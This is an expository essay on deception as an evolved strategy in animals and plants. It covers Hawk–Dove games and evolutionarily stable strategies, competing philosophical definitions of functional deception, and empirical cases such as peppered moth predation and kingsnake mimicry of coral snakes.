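# Deception as an evolved strategy in animals and plants: mimicry, feigned injury and stable mixtures of honest and deceptive signals

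## Signals, fitness and evolutionary stability

Deception in biology occurs when one organism misleads another and benefits from it. It doesn't require a mind or an intention. Some birds act injured to draw predators away from their nests, some orchids look as though they hold nectar but have none, and many harmless insects look like dangerous ones. Since the 1970s, biologists have used a mathematical theory, evolutionary game theory, to work out when such deception can last in a population.

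Hoverflies cannot sting, but many species have the black and yellow bands of a wasp. The likeness is close in some species and rough in others. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, found that wild birds could learn to tell even close printed imitations from printed wasps. Still, a bird that has learnt to avoid wasps may also avoid a banded hoverfly, and so miss a safe meal.

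The fly here is the sender and the bird is the receiver. The bands are a signal, meaning a trait or act that evolved because of the response it produces in receivers. A cue is a feature that receivers use as information although it did not evolve to inform them. Laidre and Johnstone (2013), in *Animal signals*, give the example of a mouse rustling in the undergrowth. The noise may lead a predator to the mouse, but it is a by-product of foraging. Signals and cues differ in their evolutionary history, and a body part that is not itself a signal can have a feature that is. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, write that a bird's tail is not a signal, but its length is one if selection has made it longer than is best for flying because the extra length influences other animals.

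Laidre and Johnstone use a stricter definition, which also requires that the response benefit both sender and receiver on average. A hoverfly's bands don't meet this requirement if we count only birds' encounters with hoverflies, but they may if we also count encounters with wasps. The looser definition is safer for studying deception because it leaves open whether receivers gain.

### Selection without foresight

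Some flies look like wasps because of natural selection, which involves no intention or foresight. According to "Evolution", a chapter of Skyrms's *Signals* (2010), natural selection requires variation between individuals, inheritance of the differences, and an effect of those differences on reproduction. Suppose the flies in a population vary a little in how yellow they are, and offspring resemble their parents. Birds hesitate slightly longer over the yellower flies, so slightly more of those flies survive to lay eggs. The next generation is a little yellower on average, and the process repeats.

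Behaviour can evolve in the same way if it too passes from parent to offspring. An animal's readiness to threaten a rival, or to flee from a threat, can spread through a population without any animal understanding why it works.

Biologists measure success in this process by fitness, the expected number of offspring for an individual of a given type. If a type has a fitness of two, some individuals may leave four offspring and others none, but in a large population the average will be close to two.

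For many traits, fitness depends mostly on the physical surroundings. Whales and fishes, for example, both have bodies that suit water (Li Richter and Lehtonen, 2023, *Half a century of evolutionary games*), and the water stays the same however many streamlined animals swim in it. The value of a hoverfly's bands, however, depends on how common hoverflies are relative to wasps. Where wasps outnumber hoverflies, a bird that pecks at banded insects mostly gets stung, so it does well to avoid them all. Where hoverflies vastly outnumber wasps, pecking mostly brings food, and the bands lose much of their value. Fitness that changes with how common a type is is called frequency-dependent. The dependence is negative when a type does better the rarer it is.

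In 1958, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that game theory could describe the interactions between mimetic butterflies and the birds that hunt them. The suggestion had little influence, according to Leimar and McNamara (2023) in *Game theory in biology*. Biologists took up game theory fifteen years later because of a puzzle about fighting.

### The Hawk–Dove game

Males of many snake species wrestle one another without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks do not attack when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The accepted explanation for this restraint was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, thought this explanation was insufficient because selection between whole groups works only in rather special circumstances. They asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

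Biologists answer such questions by treating the contest as a game. A strategy is a rule that specifies what an individual does in every situation it may meet, and its payoff is the resulting change in the individual's expected number of offspring. Game theory began as a theory of rational choice, but the players here do not need to reason, because strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves.

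The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game. Many accounts credit it to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that Maynard Smith and Price simulated a different, more complicated set of strategies there. The two-strategy game appears in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976).

Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 offspring. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or it is injured, which means 4 fewer offspring. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, for an average of (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. When two Doves meet, each wins half the time, for an average of 1.

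| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither an all-Hawk nor an all-Dove population is stable. A lone Hawk among Doves scores 2 while the Doves score 1, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks scores 0 while the Hawks score −1, so Doves spread.

If a share *p* of the population are Hawks and animals meet at random, a Hawk earns −1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p* on average, and a Dove earns 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* = ½. Hawks do better than Doves and increase below that share, and they do worse and decline above it. In Maynard Smith and Parker's general rule, the stable share of Hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, here 2/4. If the prize is worth more than the loss from injury, every animal fights.

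In the half-and-half mixture each animal gains ½ on average, whereas in an all-Dove population each would gain 1. Selection has therefore left every animal worse off than if all played Dove, which is a good reason to distrust any claim that a behaviour evolved for the good of the species.

When a population plays Hawk half the time, half the animals may always fight while the rest never do, or every animal may fight on half of the occasions. The payoffs are the same either way, and an observer could not tell the two cases apart by counting fights and retreats alone. Likewise, a signal that is false a third of the time might come from a minority of habitual liars or from a population in which every sender lies occasionally.

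### Equilibrium and stability

The argument so far rests on asking whether a rare newcomer would do better than the residents, and game theorists have made that question exact. Write *W*(*y*, *x*) for the payoff to an individual playing *y* against opponents who play *x*. The strategy *x* is a Nash equilibrium, a concept that biologists took from economics, if nobody can gain by departing from it alone:

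$$W(y,x) \le W(x,x) \quad \text{for every alternative } y.$$

This allows ties, and ties are a weakness. A mutant that does exactly as well as the residents can grow more common by chance, until mutants begin to meet one another. Maynard Smith and Price therefore added a second condition. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a Nash equilibrium that also satisfies

$$\text{if } W(y,x) = W(x,x) \text{ for some } y \ne x, \text{ then } W(x,y) > W(y,y).$$

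If mutants do as well against residents as residents do against each other, residents must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. No rare alternative can invade a strategy that meets this condition once that strategy is common.

All-Hawk and all-Dove both fail the first condition. The strategy "play Hawk half the time" must meet the second, because every strategy earns exactly ½ against it. If a mutant plays Hawk with some other probability *q*, the resident strategy earns 1.5 − 2*q* against the mutant, and the mutant strategy earns 1 − 2*q*² against itself. The difference, 2(*q* − ½)², is positive for every *q* other than ½, so the mixture is an ESS.

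The second condition rules out Retaliator, a strategy in the 1973 simulation that displays peacefully and strikes back if struck. Maynard Smith and Price called it an ESS in that founding paper because no rival did better against it, but Mouse, a strategy that never attacks, did equally well. With neither side starting a fight, Retaliators and Mice behave alike, so all four pairings of the two have the same payoff of 29. Retaliator is therefore stable in a weaker sense than an ESS, because Mice can accumulate by chance. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice pass 7 per cent of the population, a strategy that occasionally tries an unprovoked attack replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

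An ESS is also stable only against the strategies included in the model. Suppose that the animals in the Hawk–Dove game can tell which of them reached the prize first, and add the strategy "play Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder". Against the half-and-half population it earns ½, as every strategy does. But two animals that follow it never fight, so they average 1 against each other, while a half-and-half player earns only ½ against them. The mixture therefore fails the second condition for an ESS, and the new strategy replaces it. Maynard Smith and Parker found that when contestants can see a difference in role, the stable outcome is usually to settle the contest by role.

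### How a population gets there

The ESS test describes a resting point and leaves out the journey. For that, biologists use the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(W - \bar{W}).$$

Here *x* is the share of the population that plays a given strategy, *W* is that strategy's current fitness and *W̄* is the population's average fitness. A strategy's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below, and the change is faster the further its fitness is from the average. With the Hawk–Dove numbers, the equation becomes *dp*/*dt* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). The share of Hawks rises when they make up 10 per cent of the population, because a Hawk's fitness is then 1.7 and a Dove's is 0.9. At 90 per cent Hawks, the values are −0.7 and 0.1, so the share falls. The population reaches half Hawks and half Doves from any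 starting mixture of the two.

A population with three strategies may never settle into a stable mixture. Skyrms describes the side-blotched lizards of California, whose males come in three colours. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories. They do well against blue-throated males, which hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow-throated males look like females and mate by stealth, which works against orange males but not against blue ones. Each type can invade a population of one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, and field studies have confirmed that the three rise and fall in cycles.

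The equation is a heavy simplification. It treats reproduction as cloning and, as Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014) stress in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, assumes an infinite, perfectly mixed population. In a finite population a strategy can die out by chance, and without mutation it does not return. The equation is still the most widely used in the field, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*. Part of its appeal is that it does not depend on genes. Skyrms notes that if individuals copy others' behaviour with a probability proportional to its success, a large population follows the same equation or something close to it. The payoff is then whatever drives the copying, which may have little to do with offspring.

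### The puzzle of honest signals

Animal contests usually involve threats, and threats can be false. In Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 simulation, the best reply to a Hawk was to retreat at once. They pointed out that if animals can recognise and avoid a reckless opponent, an individual benefits from looking reckless, whether or not it would really fight. But once most members of a species put on a show of rage, selection favours individuals that partly discount the show and "call the bluff".

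Laidre and Johnstone present the argument in the general form Maynard Smith later gave it. In a population where a threat reliably means that an attack will follow, a mutant that threatens without being ready to attack drives rivals off without risking a fight it did not want. The mutant spreads until every individual threatens, and by then a threat carries no information.

Searcy and Nowicki argue that if a signal carries no useful information, receivers should evolve to ignore it. Senders would then gain nothing by producing it, and the signal should disappear. This was their objection to Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who had proposed in 1978 that biologists treat signals as attempts to manipulate the receiver and perhaps stop talking about information altogether. Manipulation explains why senders would lie, but it doesn't explain why animals respond to signals, as they plainly do.

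If lying pays, then, why do receivers go on listening? And if they listen, why does lying not take over?

Receivers can tolerate some false signals. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if it is true often enough for receivers to do better by responding to it than by ignoring it. A bird that avoids every insect with black and yellow bands misses some edible ones, but may still benefit if the stings it avoids are bad enough. This limits how much deception receivers can tolerate, but it doesn't stop senders from exceeding that limit.

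Negative frequency dependence is the obvious candidate for what limits deception. A false threat works on receivers that believe threats, but receivers benefit less from believing them as false threats become more common. Liars therefore do worse as they multiply, much as Hawks do. The Hawk–Dove game cannot show whether this keeps a mixture of honest and deceptive signals stable, because its players all have the same role. Senders and receivers have different choices to make, and their strategies evolve at the same time. In the case of the owner and the intruder, a difference in role was enough to destabilize a mixture that had looked stable, and the same could happen with signals.

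## What counts as deception when no one intends it

Whether honest and deceptive signals can coexist depends partly on which signals we call deceptive, and biologists and philosophers disagree about that. Philosophers have traditionally held that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), point out that this excludes much of animal deception. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris*, for example, copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come to it. A firefly surely doesn't intend another firefly to believe anything. Biologists call such cases functional deception, because they have the effects of deception whether or not the signaler has a mind.

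### False meaning and sender benefit

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed that deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller and responds in a way that is appropriate if Y means X, although X is not the case. Alarm calls usually go with predators, so a call that makes an animal flee when no predator is near meets the definition. But as Mitchell recognised, the caller may have mistaken a shadow for a hawk. Searcy and Nowicki therefore added that the signaller must benefit from the response by leaving more copies of its genes in later generations, so a false call that gains the caller nothing counts as an error rather than deception.

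Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects to the phrase "appropriate if Y means X". Fleeing would be appropriate if an alarm call meant that poachers were coming, so under this wording any call that benefits the caller would count as deceptive whenever there are no poachers about. The objection is stronger against the wording than against how Searcy and Nowicki apply it, because they infer a call's meaning from what it usually accompanies as well as from the response, and alarm calls don't usually accompany poachers. But researchers still have to decide what a signal means. Where predatory fireflies are common, a firefly's flash could mean "a mate is here" or "a mate or a predator is here", and only the first meaning is ever false.

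### Skyrms's measure

Skyrms wanted a definition that would cover even bacteria, so in *Signals* he did without meanings. He asked only how a signal changes the probability of each possible state of the world, given the way senders use it. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* is

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)},$$

which is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if it makes it less so. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. It deceives if it misinforms systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

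Suppose a predator is near a troop of monkeys on 20 per cent of occasions. The monkeys always call when a predator is near, and they also call on one in eight occasions when there is none, which clears rivals away from food. They therefore call on 30 per cent of all occasions, and two-thirds of the calls are true. A false call lowers the probability of the actual state, "no predator", from 80 to 33 per cent (−1.26 bits) and raises that of "predator" from 20 to 67 per cent (+1.74 bits). To decide who benefits, Skyrms compares each animal's payoff with what it would have got if the listener had known the truth. A listener that knew the truth would have stayed and eaten, so the caller gains, the listener loses, and the call is deceptive.

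The measure works less well with three states. Fallis and Lewis imagine a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from a third to a half. One of those two cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's rule you have received misinformation, even though you have learnt only something true.

The same thing happens in one of Skyrms's own games, which Fallis and Lewis illustrate with an imaginary species. The species has three equally common types of female, and the male chooses where to mate. The female's payoff is listed first in each pair of payoffs.

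| Female's type | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that, in a signalling game, terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal while aquatic females give another. A male that receives the shared signal does best on the beach, where he is guaranteed a payoff of 8. If the female is amphibious, she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got had he known her type, and he gets 8 instead of a possible 10. This is deception under Skyrms's definition. Fallis and Lewis reply that she has only withheld information, which seems right, since the male knows more than he did before the signal. Skyrms had used a version of this game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible, but his argument fails if none of the signals misleads anyone.

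Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's general idea that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but they count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They also reject his measure of benefit, which compares the sender's payoff with what it would get from a fully informed receiver. In another of their games, a false signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver were fully informed, but a different signal that misleads nobody would earn it 12. Selection therefore works against the false signal, so its presence may be an accident.

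By Fallis and Lewis's own test, a predatory firefly's mimicry is deceptive only while it is new and males have not yet adjusted to it. Suppose that a male has a 10 per cent chance of a mate nearby, a 5 per cent chance of a predator and an 85 per cent chance of neither, and that mates and predators flash alike. After a flash, the chances are 67, 33 and 0 per cent. If the flash came from a predator, the probability of a predator has risen from 5 to 33 per cent, so the male is better informed than before. Fallis and Lewis accepted this result, but Birch counts it against them because biologists treat such mimicry as a core example of deception.

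The result also depends on how we list the states. If the only states are "mate" and "no mate", the predator's flash cuts the probability of the true state, "no mate", from 90 to 33 per cent, so the flash is misleading by the same test. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which list to use. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), Fallis and Lewis changed their verdict and offered a new account of what signals mean, according to which mimics do mislead.

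### Uses that undermine a signal

Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing Skyrms's book in 2011, suggested defining deception by what keeps a signal going. Some uses of a signal help to sustain the receiver's response. He counted a use as deceptive if it would undermine that response by becoming more common. Deceptive uses can last only while enough of the other uses are true. If the monkeys called on every predator-free occasion, listeners would learn nothing from a call and would act as they do without one. Much of the definition's appeal is that it ties deception to negative frequency dependence.

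Fallis and Lewis argue that a signal can deceive without being vulnerable in this way. They change the payoffs of the mating game and allow females only two signals, one for terrestrial females and one shared by the other two types. An amphibious female gets a payoff of 2 from the shared signal and 5 from the terrestrial one, so false use spreads. By the time amphibious females give the terrestrial signal two times in seven, it misleads males, because when an amphibious female gives it, it lowers the probability that she is amphibious from a third to two-ninths. Yet taking the female onto land remains a best response however common the false use becomes. Once every amphibious female gives the terrestrial signal, it no longer misleads, because amphibious and terrestrial females are then equally likely to give it.

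Fallis and Lewis also find a truthful use of a signal that fails Godfrey-Smith's test. In the original game, suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females each give their own signal seven times in nine and the other type's signal twice in nine. Males can't be sure of either signal, so they choose the beach. If amphibious females gave their own signal more than eight times in nine, males would trust it and choose the water instead, so more honesty would undermine the original response. This objection relies on Fallis and Lewis's own formal version of the test, in which any change in the receiver's best response counts as undermining it. I would be more worried that honest mistakes would also undermine alarm calls if they became common enough, which is a simpler objection.

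McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) instead defines deception by comparing a sender with the rest of its population. Receivers adjust to the average use of a signal. A sender misuses the signal if its own use differs from that average in a way that makes receivers underestimate the probability of the true state and overestimate that of a false one. Misuse is deception if the sender gains and the receiver loses. McWhirter's dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, applies the definition to chicks that beg for food and mantis shrimps that bluff.

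If deception requires a sender to depart from the average use of a signal, there is none when every sender lies equally often. Habitual liars in a mostly honest population would be deceivers, but animals in a population where everybody lies occasionally would not, even if receivers met just as many false signals. Fallis and Lewis add that a sender can depart from the average by being more informative than its neighbours, so misuse in this sense needn't mislead anyone.

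### Function and exploitation

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define a trait or act as deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and succeeds in causing it. A trait's function is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In people, intentions can give an act its function in place of selection. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, goes further and argues that people can deceive without being aware that their behaviour has the function of causing misinformation.

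This definition requires neither gain to the deceiver nor harm to the victim. Artiga and Paternotte wanted it to cover animal equivalents of the white lie, but they knew of no real examples and had to invent them. Birch found a candidate in the pied babblers of the Kalahari. Adults give a "purr call" as they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate the call with food by the age of 14 days. After the young leave the nest, adults also purr without food in the minutes after an alarm, and the fledglings come towards them and away from the predator. The babblers are a counterexample to any definition that requires harm to the receiver, including Skyrms's and McWhirter's. Searcy and Nowicki's definition can include them, because an adult that saves a young relative benefits by leaving more copies of its genes.

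Artiga and Paternotte left open what "misinformation" means. Birch objects that, in Skyrms's sense of the word, an animal with a single alarm call for two kinds of predator is deceiving its companions, since the call always raises the probability of the predator that isn't there. Birch's definition replaces misinformation with exploitation. A signal is deceptive if it triggers a response that receivers have because it benefits them in some other situation, and if the signal raises the probability of that other situation. Selection must also have maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of the response. This definition excludes the shared alarm call, because fleeing benefits receivers whichever predator is near. The predatory firefly's flash still counts as deceptive, since males approach flashes only because some come from mates.

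In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte argued that a deceptive trait must cause the receiver to represent the world falsely by partly copying a model. This excludes the ambiguous alarm call, but it makes deception depend on whether receivers have representations. They accept that this leaves it uncertain whether bacteria can be deceived. Birch's definition avoids this problem and sensibly classifies the fireflies, the babblers and the shared call. But applying it requires knowledge of past selection, which field biologists seldom have. They usually look for a false signal that benefits the sender, which is reasonable as long as it is treated as evidence of deception and not as the definition.

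### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most on borderline cases of signalling. In the table below, the moth rests unseen on bark that matches its wings, and the honest false alarm comes from a monkey that has mistaken a shadow for a predator. The lure works because receivers already find its colour or shape attractive, and the silent animal has found food but not given the usual call.

| | Camouflaged moth | Honest false alarm | Lure using a bias | Silence about food |
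|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcy and Nowicki | No | Only if the caller gains | Only if it has a false meaning | Doubtful |
| Skyrms | If bare bark is a signal | Only if mistakes regularly pay | Only if it misinforms | If silence is a signal |
| Godfrey-Smith | If bare bark is a signal | Yes | Yes | If silence is a signal |
| McWhirter | Only if moths differ | Only if the caller is unusual and gains | Only if senders differ | Only if finders differ |
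| Artiga and Paternotte, 2017 | Yes | No | Only if its function is to misinform | Yes |
| Artiga and Paternotte, 2023 | Sometimes | No | Only if it copies a model | Sometimes |
| Birch | Outside its scope | No | Only if the response pays elsewhere | If silence is a signal |

Most of these answers follow from the wording of the definitions, and their proposers might reject some of them. Searcy and Nowicki, for instance, mean to exclude mistakes, but a monkey that calls in error meets all their conditions if its companions happen to abandon their food. The functional definitions exclude such mistakes because the call evolved through correct warnings of predators. If mistaken calls benefited callers so often that selection made monkeys more easily alarmed, the extra false alarms would have a deceptive function, even though each caller was still sincerely alarmed.

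Some Australian crab spiders lure honeybees. They reflect more ultraviolet light than the flowers they sit on, which makes them stand out to the bees, and the bees prefer flowers with spiders to flowers without. If strong contrast usually goes with nectar, the spider falsely indicates nectar and most of the definitions of deception apply. If bees like contrast only because of how their eyes work, the spider isn't falsely indicating anything, and "manipulation" would be a better word. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, accept that signals without reliable information can exist by exploiting a receiver's bias. They expect signals to be reliable on average only at evolutionary equilibrium.

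### Concealing and misinforming

The moth and the silent finder have nearly the same entries in the table, and both raise the question of whether hiding the truth counts as deception. Artiga and Paternotte first allowed that it could, but in 2023 they decided that a deceiver must produce or sustain a false representation. On this view, a moth deceives a bird that represents the trunk as empty, but not a bird that has no representation of prey at all.

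Probabilities give another way to draw the line. Suppose moths rest on 10 per cent of trunks and birds can spot half of them. Of every 100 trunks, 95 look bare, and 5 of those have a moth, so seeing a bare trunk lowers the chance of a moth from 10 per cent to about 5. Where a moth is hiding, the lower figure is further from the truth. If birds could never spot a moth, every trunk would look bare and the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The moths would be perfectly concealed, but the bare look would not misinform the birds. Concealment misinforms only when receivers can learn something from a failed search.

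Silence can also mislead. In a group whose members usually call when they find food, silence is evidence that there is none, and an animal that keeps quiet about a find exploits this. The evolutionary biologist Marc Hauser counts such silence as functional deception if the animal benefits from it. Searcy and Nowicki are unconvinced. They imagine an animal that calls only when it has found more food than it can eat. Its companions would like to hear about smaller finds too, but it breaks no convention by keeping quiet about them. They also doubt that the idea applies to fights or courtship, in which neither party expects cooperation.

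### What deception requires of a mind

Mitchell also sorted animal deception into four levels, according to how the deceiver produces it. At the first level, an organism deceives because of how it is built, as a butterfly with false eyespots does. This requires no mind, so plants can do it too. At the second, an animal senses another organism and responds with a fixed act, as when an insect plays dead on meeting a predator. The third level involves trial and error, so the animal must be able to connect what it did with what followed, but it needn't know why the trick works. Mitchell put birds that feign injury at this level, although experiments are needed to tell whether they act with a goal. Only a deceiver at the fourth level recognises what another animal believes and acts to change it.

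The levels concern how an individual comes to behave as it does, whereas the functional definitions concern why the behaviour persists. Flexible behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a high level. Predatory fireflies can adjust their flashes to the species of the approaching male, but few people would say that they reason about what he believes.

Primates are the most likely candidates for the highest level of deception. Researchers use the term tactical deception for cases in which an animal uses an act from its normal repertoire to mislead another. The primatologist Frans de Waal described a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, Yeroen, who hurt his hand in a fight with a male called Nikkie. Yeroen limped afterwards, but only when Nikkie was around. He may have understood that Nikkie would think him badly hurt, or he may have learned to limp because Nikkie left him alone when he did. One animal's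 behaviour after one injury isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Artiga and Paternotte cite Brandon Wheeler's 2009 finding that subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when no predators are present, which distracts dominant animals and gives the callers access to more food. This is better evidence of deception than Yeroen's limp because the benefit to the caller recurs. It is no better as evidence about beliefs, since a capuchin only has to learn that food becomes available after it calls. The evidence about beliefs would be stronger if a caller took account of what its listeners knew, for example by staying silent when they could plainly see that there was no predator.

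Searcy and Nowicki regard mental states as largely irrelevant to whether deception evolves, because a listener fooled by a false alarm loses the same meal whatever the caller was thinking. Mental states matter more for predicting what an individual will do next. A monkey that has learnt one successful trick will probably repeat it, but one that understands false beliefs could invent another trick.

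## Camouflage and mimicry

Most camouflage and mimicry belongs at the lowest of Mitchell's four levels, because the deceiver needs only a suitable body. Some animals escape notice. Others are easy to see, but predators or prey mistake them for something else.

In background matching, an animal's colours and patterns resemble those of the surface it rests on. Disruptive colouring uses bold markings that run to the edge of the body and break up its outline, so a predator sees unconnected patches instead of the shape of an animal. In masquerade, the predator sees the whole animal but mistakes it for an uninteresting object. Some caterpillars, for example, look like twigs and hold their bodies out from the branch at the angle a twig would.

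A mimic copies another organism's signal. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, describe the two best-known forms. In Batesian mimicry, an edible species evolves to look like an inedible or dangerous one, as hoverflies look like wasps. In Müllerian mimicry, several defended species share one warning pattern, which is honest because a predator does well to avoid them all. In a third form, aggressive mimicry, a predator or parasite resembles something its victim finds attractive or harmless. Mimicry also occurs in plants, including orchids that look like flowers with nectar, and within species, as when female hummingbirds look like males.

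The naturalist Fritz Müller explained shared warning patterns by assuming that predators must attack a fixed number of defended prey before they learn to avoid them. Suppose the birds in a wood kill 100 insects of any new pattern before they learn. If two stinging species, one with 1,000 members and the other with 9,000, have different patterns, each loses 100. If they share a pattern, they lose 100 between them, about 10 from the rarer species and 90 from the more common one. Both species gain, and the rarer one gains far more. A Müllerian mimic therefore does better as its pattern becomes more common, whereas a Batesian mimic does worse as mimics become more common.

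### Moths on bark

The peppered moth has a pale, speckled form and a black one. The black form became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot darkened the trees, and it has declined quickly since 1970. The usual explanation is that birds eat more of whichever form stands out against the bark. Early experiments supported this, but critics objected that researchers had often placed moths at unnaturally high densities and on tree trunks, where moths might seldom rest. Some researchers had pinned dead moths to the bark.

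The biologist Michael Majerus designed a much larger experiment to answer these objections. He died in 2009 before publishing the results, which Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. Majerus worked in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge. Each night he released one moth into each of 12 netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches. He removed the sleeves before dawn and, four hours after sunrise, checked which moths had gone.

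Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years. Of these, 963 of the 4,522 pale moths (21 per cent) and 100 of the 342 black moths (29 per cent) disappeared. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a black moth's chance of surviving a day was 91 per cent of a pale moth's, with a confidence interval from 84 to 97 per cent. Since the moths live for several days, this difference is enough to explain why the black form fell from 12 per cent of the local population in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007.

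Majerus saw birds of nine species take about a quarter of the peppered moths that disappeared. Some of the others may have flown away, but peppered moths rarely fly by day unless something disturbs them. While climbing the trees, he also found 135 wild moths at rest, 35 per cent of them on trunks, so the older experiments were less unnatural than critics had supposed. Bats, which some had suggested as the real cause, showed no preference between the two forms in a separate experiment.

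A bird can learn only from the moths it finds, because it gets no sign that it has overlooked one. In some species this learning favours rare types of camouflage, because predators become better at spotting the common ones. However, Cook and colleagues found no significant change in selection against black moths as these fell from 13 per cent of Majerus's releases to 2 per cent. With only 14 black moths in the final year, the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect of rarity, but the colour of the bark seems to have mattered more.

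### When a predator should attack

A predator that attacks a Batesian mimic learns from the encounter because it gets a meal, unlike a predator that overlooks a moth. Whether a predator should attack the next look-alike depends on what proportion of them are mimics.

Suppose a bird cannot tell hoverflies from wasps. A fraction *f* of these insects are hoverflies, each worth *B* to the bird, and attacking a wasp costs it *C*. The average payoff from an attack is

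$$fB - (1-f)C.$$

If the bird gets nothing by leaving the insect alone, it should attack when this is positive, which means when

$$f > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating a hoverfly and loses 4 from a wasp sting. Attacking then benefits the bird on average only if more than 80 per cent of the insects are hoverflies. An attack loses the bird 0.5 on average when 70 per cent are hoverflies, and gains it 0.5 when 90 per cent are. Hoverflies can therefore outnumber wasps by almost four to one and still be safe. If a sting only cancelled out the value of one meal, the threshold would be 50 per cent. In Müllerian mimicry, eating either species harms the bird, so there is no threshold.

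The threshold makes a hoverfly's protection frequency-dependent. Once hoverflies pass it, both they and the wasps lose their protection. The change is abrupt here only because every bird knows *f* exactly. Real predators have to estimate it from the prey they have attacked, so protection fades gradually. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* reports simulations of predators that learn while hunting ants, ant mimics and other prey. The attack rate on mimics was 58 per cent when they made up 5 per cent of the prey, and over 70 per cent when they made up a third.

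Other food makes the bird more cautious. If it could gain *A* elsewhere in the time an attack takes, the threshold becomes (*A* + *C*)/(*B* + *C*), which is 90 per cent when *A* is 0.5. Over several generations, though, more food can support more predators, and Kikuchi, Barfield and colleagues (2022) found that this can reverse the simple predictions about mimics. Predators may also taste prey before deciding whether to eat it. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* examines this response to unreliable warning signals. If tasting reduced the harm of a mistake from 4 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 80 to 33 per cent.

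When hoverflies are rare enough relative to wasps, a bird does best to avoid all banded insects, even if it knows exactly how many are hoverflies. But a bird that never attacks banded insects has no way to find out if wasps become scarce, so its knowledge can go out of date.

### Mimics without their models

Where there are no models, *f* is 1 and mimicry should fail. The biologist David Pfennig and his colleagues tested this with harmless kingsnakes, which have coloured rings like those of venomous coral snakes. They made 1,200 life-size replicas, according to Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* (2001), and set them out in the Carolinas, where the scarlet kingsnake resembles the local coral snake, and in Arizona, where a different kingsnake resembles a different coral snake. Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, reports that they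 measured the share of attacks that fell on the kingsnake replicas. The researcher who scored the attacks did not know where each replica had been.

In *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig reported that predators avoided kingsnake replicas where coral snakes lived but not where they were absent. They found the same pattern with two pairs of species, so a local accident is unlikely. The experiment does not show how the predators came to avoid the rings. A coral snake's bite can kill, so trial and error is a dangerous way to learn, and some of the avoidance may be inherited. Either way, a predator that avoids every ringed snake never learns that most of them might be harmless.

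This may help explain a case in the Sandhills of North Carolina. No one has seen a coral snake there since 1960, yet the local kingsnakes have since come to resemble coral snakes more closely, according to PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous*. By the attack rule, the rings should no longer protect the kingsnakes. But predators that inherit their caution, or that come from places where coral snakes survive, could go on avoiding ringed snakes for many generations. Kikuchi and Pfennig also note that kingsnakes are more exact mimics where coral snakes are rare, which suggests that selection for accuracy is stronger where coral snakes are scarce but not absent.

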